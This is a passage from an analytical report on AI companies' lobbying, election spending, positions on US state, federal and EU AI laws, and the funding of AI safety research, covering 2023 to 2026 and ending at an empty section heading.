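The firms had a fair point about conflicting laws. Complying with fifty sets of rules is a fixed cost, so the argument that regulation creates entry barriers also supports a single national law. This objection is strong against laws like Colorado's on discrimination, which covered many ordinary businesses, but weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which exempt small developers. The moratorium also had a serious flaw, because it would have blocked state rules without replacing them with national ones.

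After President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, the industry kept pressing Congress. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) found that the super PACs backed by Andreessen Horowitz's founders and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, consistently wanted one national framework to replace state rules.

By 2026 legislators were offering AI companies freedom from some state duties if they accepted some federal ones. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times'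 *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

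In July the two legislators and several colleagues introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill provides for audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Its duties increase with the size of the developer, and one of its sponsors said it would focus on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

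In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). OpenAI was the most supportive of these talks (Gold and Wu 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). It had fought SB 1047 two years earlier, so either its view of the danger had changed or it was willing to accept federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. Congress was moving slowly, and none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

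### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft, which leaked in October 2026, would let the Commerce Department block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Even then, the department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model, as Stanciuc reported.

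Hashim (2026) compared Anthropic's draft AI bill with the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Both bills would require developers to hire outside evaluators and would preempt state laws on advanced AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But under Anthropic's draft, the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

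The draft would require the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noticed that it didn't mention the harm from leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would make it harder than under existing law to get a court order against a dangerous model, because it would stop state courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

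Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape control and AI that automates AI research. He thinks Anthropic wrote it to protect itself from a government that had already targeted the company. That motive is more sympathetic than greed, and the fear has some basis, since an official who can block any model can also punish a company for its politics. But Anthropic could have addressed this with a right of appeal, without letting evaluators certify themselves.

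Gold's (2026) *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* described Anthropic, long known for promoting safety, as on the defensive within days of the leak. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas written as legislation, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped would become law. Mowshowitz answered that people who circulate a bill show what they would accept. In December, Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

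The draft only partly fits the exemption version. Anthropic was asking for lighter rules than Congress was already considering, but Cimino's defence didn't rely on promises of growth or victory over China. The draft doesn't fit the entry-barrier version at all, because cheap, self-certified audits would help a newcomer as much as they would help Anthropic.

### The delay in Europe

The 2026 European amendment postponed duties due to start that August. Developers of high-risk systems such as hiring software now have until December 2027 to comply, and those whose AI is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, have until August 2028. These rules apply to companies of any size, with some concessions for small ones.

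European businesses led the campaign for a delay. In July 2025 more than 40 companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause and warned that the rules threatened Europe's ability to compete. CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, also wanted a pause. The Commission proposed a pause four months later. This supports the exemption version, although the Commission also had a practical reason, because the technical standards were late.

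### How often firms wanted stricter rules

The table sets out the main positions that firms took in public, directly or through trade groups.

| Episode | Developers covered | Favoured stricter rules | Favoured lighter rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing, 2023 | Those above an unspecified capability threshold | OpenAI, Microsoft | Google, IBM, Andreessen | No law |
| EU AI Act, 2022–24 | High-risk systems of any size; extra duties for models above 10²⁵ calculations | No large firm | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral | Passed without a blanket high-risk label |
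| SB 1047, 2024 | Models above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Anthropic, hesitantly and after amendments; Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, many start-ups | Vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | Mainly those with over $500 million in revenue | Anthropic; Meta mildly welcomed it | OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, a trade group that Google helps fund | Signed |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Over $100 million in computing, later $500 million in revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic, for the weaker final version | Anthropic, on the first version; Meta and Hugging Face through the AI Alliance; an Andreessen Horowitz partner | Signed in weaker form |
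| State moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Removed, 99–1 |
| US federal bills, 2026 | Mainly the largest | OpenAI supported the Senate talks | Anthropic's draft; super PACs backed by Andreessen Horowitz's founders wanted preemption | No bill on the House floor by mid-September |
| EU delay, 2026 | High-risk systems of any size | No large firm | Mistral, Airbus, a trade group for Google and Meta | Passed |

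In all eight episodes, at least one large firm wanted lighter rules than others were proposing. The first was the only one in which a large firm asked for a rule that might have been much harder for newcomers to meet than for the firm itself, and even then Altman wanted to exempt small developers. When a large firm supported a strict state law, the law exempted small companies. This is strong evidence against the view that large AI firms generally seek regulation to keep newcomers out.

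However, eight famous disputes are not a random sample. Companies may have asked privately for barriers to entry, or sought them in technical standards that few journalists read. A firm can also support a popular bill in public while its trade group opposes it. And laws can help large companies even when those companies oppose them, as the drug safety laws of the 1960s may have done.

### The capture charge against Anthropic

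In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a rush of state laws that was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because it exempted smaller companies, and that start-ups were among its most important customers.

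Amodei was right about the exemption. SB 53 constrains Anthropic's largest rivals most, and Anthropic could benefit because it already published similar documents. But that advantage is small, and it came from a rule that gave the public more information. Under Wei and colleagues' test, this would be capture only if the public ended up worse off, which Sacks didn't show. He also had his own interests as an investor in technology companies.

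Sacks also overlooked how often Anthropic had argued for weaker laws. In these episodes, the company usually supported requiring developers to disclose information, but resisted letting officials punish or stop them before a disaster. It asked California to limit that kind of enforcement, criticised New York's fines, and then drafted a federal bill that made it hard to block dangerous models. There are honest reasons for this preference, since officials may misjudge a risk that nobody can measure well, but a company that sells models also has a commercial reason to share it. The most serious charge against Anthropic is that it sought rules too weak for the dangers it described.

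### The argument from competition with China

People who oppose AI laws now cite China at least as often as economic growth. In 2024 Transformer relayed a Politico report that companies were spending tens of millions of dollars to block strict rules "and get lawmakers to worry about China instead". In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI said that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. OpenAI used this national security claim to support a request for freedom to train on copyrighted work, which would save the company money. It argued that without that freedom the race would effectively be over.

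The usual argument is that whichever country leads in AI will gain lasting military and economic power, and that safety rules slow American developers but not Chinese ones, so each rule makes a Chinese victory more likely. Abiri calls the conclusion the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that an extra month of speed protects a country more than any oversight could. He does not dispute that national security matters, but argues that sacrificing regulation does not protect it, because the case for doing so rests on three false assumptions.

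One assumption is that a lead in AI lasts. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that gave up safety rules would gain only a brief advantage. But a supporter of the race could cite the same figures, because when two rivals are nearly level, even a short delay can decide which is ahead. The best Chinese models were still some months behind in late 2026, so American companies had not lost their lead.

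Another assumption is that rules slow innovation. Abiri answers that investors like clear rules, that uncertainty about liability can keep a company from acting, and that environmental standards for cars helped create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. The car example shows only that some rules encourage some inventions. Publishing a required safety report might take a few employees a few weeks, but waiting for an agency's approval could delay a model for months.

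Abiri's best argument is against the assumption that deregulation makes a country safer overall. Criminals can use a poorly secured American model to attack American hospitals whether or not China is behind in AI. He expects the dangers to grow from cyberattacks and disinformation to biological weapons and eventually to systems nobody can control. If each country drops its safeguards to stay ahead of the others, all of them become more vulnerable, which he calls mutually assured deregulation. He adds that the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it suits technology companies and politicians, though that would not make it wrong.

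The best reasons to take competition seriously start with military and intelligence work. A government with the best model could find weaknesses in an enemy's software before the enemy repaired them. American law also can't bind Chinese developers, several of which let anyone download their models. If strict testing rules made American models much worse or slower to arrive, customers might switch to Chinese models that hadn't been through those tests. Finally, a comfortable lead gives a country time to pause for safety, which it may feel it can't do if it is behind.

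These are good reasons to count delay as a drawback, but not to reject every rule, because a legislator still has to compare the delay with the danger a particular rule would reduce. The argument is strong against a slow licensing system. It is much weaker against SB 53, which mostly requires large companies to publish documents, and has almost no strength against a state law on hiring software, since China gains nothing when an American employer checks its software for bias.

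Companies also disagree about whether to restrict chip sales to China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants strict limits on sales of advanced chips, so that democracies keep their lead. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that such limits mainly help Chinese chipmakers. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need the chips, and Nvidia wants to sell them. Each man's view of national security matches his company's interest, though one of them may still be right.

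If the exemption version is right, officials who hear these arguments will weaken the rules. Sometimes they did, as with the European delay. But the Senate voted almost unanimously against the moratorium, although many senators accepted that the country was in a race. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk were all calling for more government oversight, and Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". The industry had helped persuade Washington that rules could make the country lose its lead, and Trump continued to resist them after the three executives had asked for some.

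## How much have AI companies spent on influence, and what did it buy?

To study how much AI firms influence officials, researchers have interviewed people who watch policymaking closely and searched news reports for signs of pressure. Journalists and watchdog groups have added up what the firms pay lobbyists and election committees. These payments have grown very quickly since 2024, but laws they changed are much harder to identify.

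### How companies reach officials

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The table gives the most common answers, along with donations, which came up much less often.

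| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | An example the experts gave |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies run workshops for officials on which harms matter most |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Developers withhold details of their training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
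| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Andreessen Horowitz promised in 2023 to fund friendly candidates |

Most of these channels cost little compared with an election campaign. One expert said that politicians feel obliged to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they know far more than anyone else in the room. The staffer compared arguing with them to disputing the military's statistics with the military.

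The experts mostly described companies setting the agenda with promises and appeals to national interest. Companies told officials that rules would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, or that safety and innovation were opposites. An AI ethics researcher thought that attention to programs that write text and draw pictures, a distraction unrelated to extinction, let police, military and surveillance uses go unexamined.

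Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed firms using policy against their competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had little to protect because they had not yet made their products profitable. That reason no longer holds, since by September 2026 investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). An economist gave a better reason. The cost of computers already keeps out nearly everyone, so the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

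The former staffer suggested a subtler commercial motive. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, because such a law costs it nothing and forces its rivals to catch up. Anthropic's position on SB 53, which it took a year and a half later, fits this description quite well.

Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy, although many were uneasy about how much influence it had. Little such policy existed at the time, since Congress had passed no general AI law and California's legislators had only begun to consider SB 1047.

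The counts in the table need careful reading because each expert adds one to the total, whether they think agenda-setting is everywhere or saw it once. The list of channels may also have prompted experts to mention some they would not have thought of themselves. Wei and colleagues chose the experts partly through people they knew. They asked only about harmful influence, so the interviews can't show how often companies gave officials good advice.

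They report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If so, the firms' public positions on AI bills make the companies look friendlier to strict rules than they were, which is a further reason to doubt the entry-barrier version of the critics' argument.

### Tactics and excuses in the news

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 tactics they call "capture mechanisms", from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do. They found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common were attempts to shape public debate, followed by breaking or stretching existing laws on copyright, privacy, competition and labour.

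Forty-nine of the articles also included arguments that people used to justify these tactics. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15), national interest, and competitiveness (12). Less common arguments included claims that rules were inconsistent, that lawmakers misunderstood the technology, and that companies could regulate themselves.

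None of the 11 recurring arguments concerned catastrophic risk, although the researchers chose articles from the months around three international AI summits, including the British one in November 2023, which was largely about catastrophe. The researchers are severe critics of the industry, so they had no reason to overlook a cynical warning.

But the researchers were looking for excuses for capture, and nearly all the excuses they found were arguments against regulation. Someone reading for such excuses might not record an executive who says that AI could kill everyone and should need a licence. The result is good evidence that companies seeking lighter rules rely on promises, as the exemption version predicts, but much weaker evidence about whether warnings give the firms authority.

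The choice of articles also affected the counts, because a collection of articles about capture will naturally contain many examples of it. The researchers took 25 articles from a collection they had shared with one another in a private forum, and 75 from the news agency Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles. The movement of staff between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively.

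Even the Reuters figures depend on a generous definition. One of the 27 mechanisms occurs when a government adopts the industry's way of describing an issue, so a minister who worries that a law will slow growth could count even if he reached that opinion on his own. The two people who read each article also often disagreed at first.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much regulatory capture occurs or test whether any tactic affected a regulation. Yet they conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. It may be one, but a count of tactics in news reports can't establish that, because some of those tactics may have failed.

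### What companies spend on lobbying

US law requires companies to disclose their federal lobbying spending every quarter. In October 2026 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, added up the latest filings in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. It found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million between July and September, 61% more than a year earlier. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

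POGO's growth figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the figures in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) add up to $4.42 million. Totals can differ if only one count includes the filings of outside lobbying firms as well as those of the companies that hired them. Both sources show the same trend, but their individual figures aren't comparable with each other.

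The older technology companies still spend far more, as the totals for the first half of 2026 show.

| Company | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $13.1 million |
| Amazon | $8.8 million |
| Google | $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | $5.0 million |
| Anthropic | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | $2.2 million |

The figures for the last four companies come from a Financial Times report summarised in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Anthropic had nearly tripled its spending in a year and OpenAI had nearly doubled its own, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as before. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta led again in the third quarter with $5.9 million.

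Much of the larger companies' lobbying money has little to do with AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes that they also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, trade and children's safety. Anthropic's spending is more concentrated on AI. In the second quarter of 2026, its lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). But filings list the subjects of lobbying, not what the company requested, so a company could report "AI safety standards" whether it wanted them stronger or weaker.

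Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reported that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for work related to AI in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* found that more than 3,500 people lobbied on AI at least once that year, an increase of nearly 170% over three years.

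Only 30% of those lobbyists worked for software and services companies. The rest worked for hospitals, banks, broadcasters, manufacturers, weapons makers and others. Dean Ball warned that established professions and industries might press a regulator to protect them from AI, and these groups evidently have the lobbyists to try. Some of these businesses buy AI and want low prices, while others, such as publishers, want AI companies to pay them. Lobbying on AI is therefore a poor measure of what AI developers want.

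The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that technology companies spent about €151 million a year on lobbying the European Union, up from €113 million in 2023. That total covers every subject from privacy to app stores, not just AI. An expert told Wei and colleagues that 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with industry.

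All these sums are small compared with what the companies have at stake. Anthropic's lobbying in the first half of 2026 cost less than 0.25% of its $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies spent so little on politics if the favours they could get were so valuable. Perhaps money buys little, or perhaps firms don't need to pay much because officials already want what a growing industry offers. Wei and colleagues' interviews with experts suggest the second explanation is at least partly right for AI, since the channels of influence the experts mentioned most were conversations.

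### The two election networks

Only four of the experts interviewed in early 2024 called donations an important channel of influence. Two years later, AI companies, executives and investors were among the largest donors in American politics. The Campaign Legal Center reported that they had given more than $180 million to election groups ahead of the November 2026 midterms. Most of the election spending went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates.

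Leading the Future, the largest network, began in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. According to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that its super PAC's filings for the period showed $50.8 million. The larger figure may have included pledges or gifts to related groups, but announcing it served the network's aim of frightening legislators.

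Public First, which started a few months later, wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that the money not go towards elections. Even so, a gift that pays for a group's staff and advertising frees other donors' money for campaigns. The non-profit had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to a news article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted.

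Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reported that Meta joined neither network and promised tens of millions of dollars to its own super PACs.

By late June, groups that favor AI regulation, like Public First, had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, and groups on the other side, like Leading the Future, had spent $22 million, according to figures Fortune (2026) took from Transformer. An advocate of regulation told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but the filings don't support that.

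Anthropic may have supported Public First to get rules that hurt its competitors. Paying to elect people who favour strict rules is what a large firm would do under the entry-barrier version. But that version also requires the rules to burden small firms more than large ones, and the best-known law of Public First's favourite candidate exempts small firms.

### The race against Alex Bores

That candidate was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where the winner of the Democratic primary is almost certain to win the seat. Leading the Future made him its first target. By Stan's figures, it spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Sledge's total for the two networks is slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is more than two-fifths of the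 $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

Bores finished second in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and had once worked for the district's retiring congressman. Leading the Future could say it had defeated the author of an AI law, but New York was going to send a supporter of AI regulation to Washington whichever of the two men won. Nobody knows whether Bores lost because of the advertisements. They presumably turned some voters against him, but they also made a little-known assemblyman famous and brought him $15 million in help.

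Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). As a losing candidate, he has reason to say so, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also described supporters of AI safety rules as "far from silenced" by that day's primaries.

A major aim of the spending was to silence people. Leading the Future copied a network of super PACs that cryptocurrency companies had built for the 2024 elections. That network spent tens of millions of dollars to defeat the industry's critics and reward its friends in both parties. In 2025, Congress passed the law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of digital currency. President Trump also supported the law, so the super PACs may not have been solely responsible. Still, a legislator who saw a colleague lose might reasonably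 decide to leave cryptocurrency alone.

This method suited AI less well, because voters cared about AI. Few people choose a senator for his views on stablecoins, but by 2026 many were angry about data centres and afraid for their jobs. A Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center found that 70% opposed building AI data centres in their area. Stigler thought industries could win favours because voters have little reason to study the issues. When voters do pay attention, an attack paid for by AI investors can help the candidate it targets.

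### The retreat and the November results

Leading the Future looked effective in March. It spent between $500,000 and $750,000 supporting each of Jessica Steinmann and Chris Gober in Texas and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and all three won or were on course to win their Republican primaries, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Steinmann also had Trump's endorsement, which probably helped her more than the money. But by the end of June, Fortune found that AI companies were "getting very little in return" across 35 elections.

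The networks then pulled back. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races, though Leading the Future still had about $34 million. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. That explanation is plausible, but Leading the Future did not give its reasons, and it may also have wanted to save money for later.

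It eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Among competitive races, it spent the most in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs put $4.8 million into supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. On the same day, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

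These defeats are weak evidence about the effect of the money, because Democrats did well across the country and won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits voters' anger about data centres with part of that success. Republicans backed by AI super PACs may have lost for the same reasons as other Republicans. Victories in safe seats are even weaker evidence, because those candidates would have won without the money, which donors give to gain their goodwill.

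AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole campaign, according to a tracker that Stan cites. The total may change a little as post-election reports come in. That is a large sum for a single issue, but Elon Musk alone gave about $250 million to groups supporting Trump in 2024. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

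The public record also leaves out some of the spending. The Intercept reported that Leading the Future passed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Outsiders can't easily judge what the money was for without knowing which consultants and broadcasters received it.

### What the money changed

Spending measures how hard AI companies try to influence government, although people who accuse the industry of capture often cite it as a measure of power. Companies try harder when they are in trouble. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying, more than four times as much as a year before, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). It was then fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Trump's officials were calling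 the company "woke". In October, after another record quarter, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI. Higher spending by the companies might turn out to coincide with worse treatment by the government.

Access is a better sign of influence than spending, but officials can listen to a company and then ignore it. This happens with written comments on proposed federal rules, which agencies must consider and usually publish. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments from wealthy groups to reject them, which helps a rule survive in court. But the evidence is mixed, since other research has found that businesses influence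 final rules more than other commenters do.

Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and inquiries about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, and universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This is evidence against the idea that companies control officials by supplying most of the facts. But the researchers counted citations, and the most valuable thing a developer knows is how its own unreleased models behave, for which there is nothing to cite. They also measured what people sent to the agencies, not what the agencies used.

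A charge of capture depends on outcomes. By the November 2026 election, after a year of record lobbying, the companies still had not won their clearest request, a federal law overriding state AI laws. Leading the Future was created largely to win that law. NOTUS reported that Congress had twice refused to limit state laws in 2025 because members of both parties objected.

The industry did better with the White House. Amazon, Google and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and he went on to revoke President Biden's order on AI and to challenge state laws. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, says that the industry's early spending produced clear "returns". But the Republican Party had promised to repeal Biden's order in its July 2024 platform, months before the inauguration gifts, so the gifts can't explain that decision. They could have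 helped the donors influence later ones. Such influence is more plausible in the campaign against state laws, since OpenAI and Google had asked for federal preemption nine months before Trump ordered it. However, Andreessen and other investors had been advising his circle for much longer, and some of his officials were already technology investors.

Lobbying success is also hard to judge when Congress does nothing. POGO cites a count of at least 99 federal AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms. The largest firms wanted no new duties, so they benefit when a bill that would impose them dies, but most bills die in any Congress, whether or not anyone lobbies against them. The same firms also wanted federal law to override state laws, and inaction by Congress leaves the laws in California and New York in place.

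The influence that would matter most is the hardest to trace. A legislator who watched $8 million go into the campaign against Bores might quietly drop a bill, and no filing would record it. The agenda-setting that experts described to Wei and colleagues is also hard to trace, because an official who never thinks of a rule leaves no record of rejecting it. Critics are right that researchers who study only bills and votes will miss this influence, but that is no reason to assume it exists. If super PACs were frightening state legislators, fewer legislators should have sponsored strict AI bills after June 2026, yet in September the Massachusetts senate was considering one of the strictest so far.

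The Congress that meets in January 2027 offers a better test. Dozens of its members will have had help from one network or the other, many of them in safe seats where the money did not decide the result. Researchers could compare their votes on preemption with those of colleagues from the same party and similar districts who received no help. Both networks chose candidates who already agreed with them, so researchers would have to account for that, perhaps by looking at members who had said nothing about AI before the networks backed them.

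## Who funds and employs the people who study AI risk?

Politicians who want to check a company's claims about AI need experts who don't depend on that company. Some critics argue that such experts are becoming scarce because both promises and warnings about AI draw them to the largest firms.

People who believe AI will soon transform or endanger the world have a reason to work on the most advanced models, since a safety method tested on last year's model may fail on next year's. But training or closely examining those models takes computers, data and engineers that few organisations outside the large firms can afford. Researchers therefore take jobs at the firms or ask them for access, and donors who share the worry pay for projects that need the same access. This leaves universities and governments with fewer people who understand the newest systems. Officials then rely more on the firms'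 experts, and few outsiders can check those experts' claims.

### Where the researchers and computers are

AI researchers have moved to industry. About 21% of new AI PhD graduates from North American universities took jobs there in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. The number of AI professors leaving for companies each year rose eightfold after 2006. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. In 2021 American government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. Nur Ahmed, who published these figures with two colleagues in 2023, said many academics had given up lines of research because they couldn't compete with industry, according to beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*.

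Industry has kept its lead since then. In 2024, companies produced nearly 90% of the models that Stanford University's AI Index counted as notable. The research group Epoch AI estimated that companies' share of the computing power in large AI supercomputers rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

These figures show that expertise moved to companies, but not that it moved because of claims about AI's future. Companies also pay far more than universities, so a graduate who doesn't care whether AI causes extinction or cures cancer might take the same job for the salary.

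A Brookings paper warns that if only a few organizations control the best models, the usual harms of monopoly could follow, including less competition in research. It quotes a US government commission that thought the industry's consolidation threatened the country's competitiveness. That concern is an argument for giving universities public money for computers.

Universities still do much of the safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. With help from a language model, the researchers identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities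 did.

The companies concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release, and largely left research on bias to academics. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, medical use or copyright. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, but the share at universities was only 6%, so incentives can't be the whole explanation. Academics may neglect these subjects because they can't see how customers use the models, in which case the companies' control of data matters more than the salaries they pay.

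### Who pays for safety work

No public accounts cover all spending on AI safety, and AI companies don't publish what they spend on their own safety staff. Some of the larger sums that funders have announced or recorded give a rough idea of the scale.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker | About $336 million, 2017 to 2023 | Research, training and policy work on AI risk |
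| Open Philanthropy | $40 million, 2025 | Technical safety research |
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists | Over $10 million, 2023 | Outside research on testing models |
| OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt | $10 million, 2023 | Outside research on controlling superhuman AI |
| British government | £100 million, 2023 | The taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute |
| American government | Up to $10 million, 2024 | Its own AI safety institute |
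| British-led group of governments, companies and charities | £15 million, 2025 | Research on keeping AI under control |

By these figures, one philanthropic funder has paid for much of the work outside companies and governments. The companies' grants to outsiders are very small compared with the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its share sale.

AI companies have not always given their own safety researchers the resources they promised. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team within a year, and former employees said the team had never received close to that share.

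Some philanthropists who fund AI safety research have ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 and later moved much of his stake to a non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to safety research, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If much of that goes to AI safety, the field's funding will depend partly on Anthropic's share price.

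### The Horizon fellows

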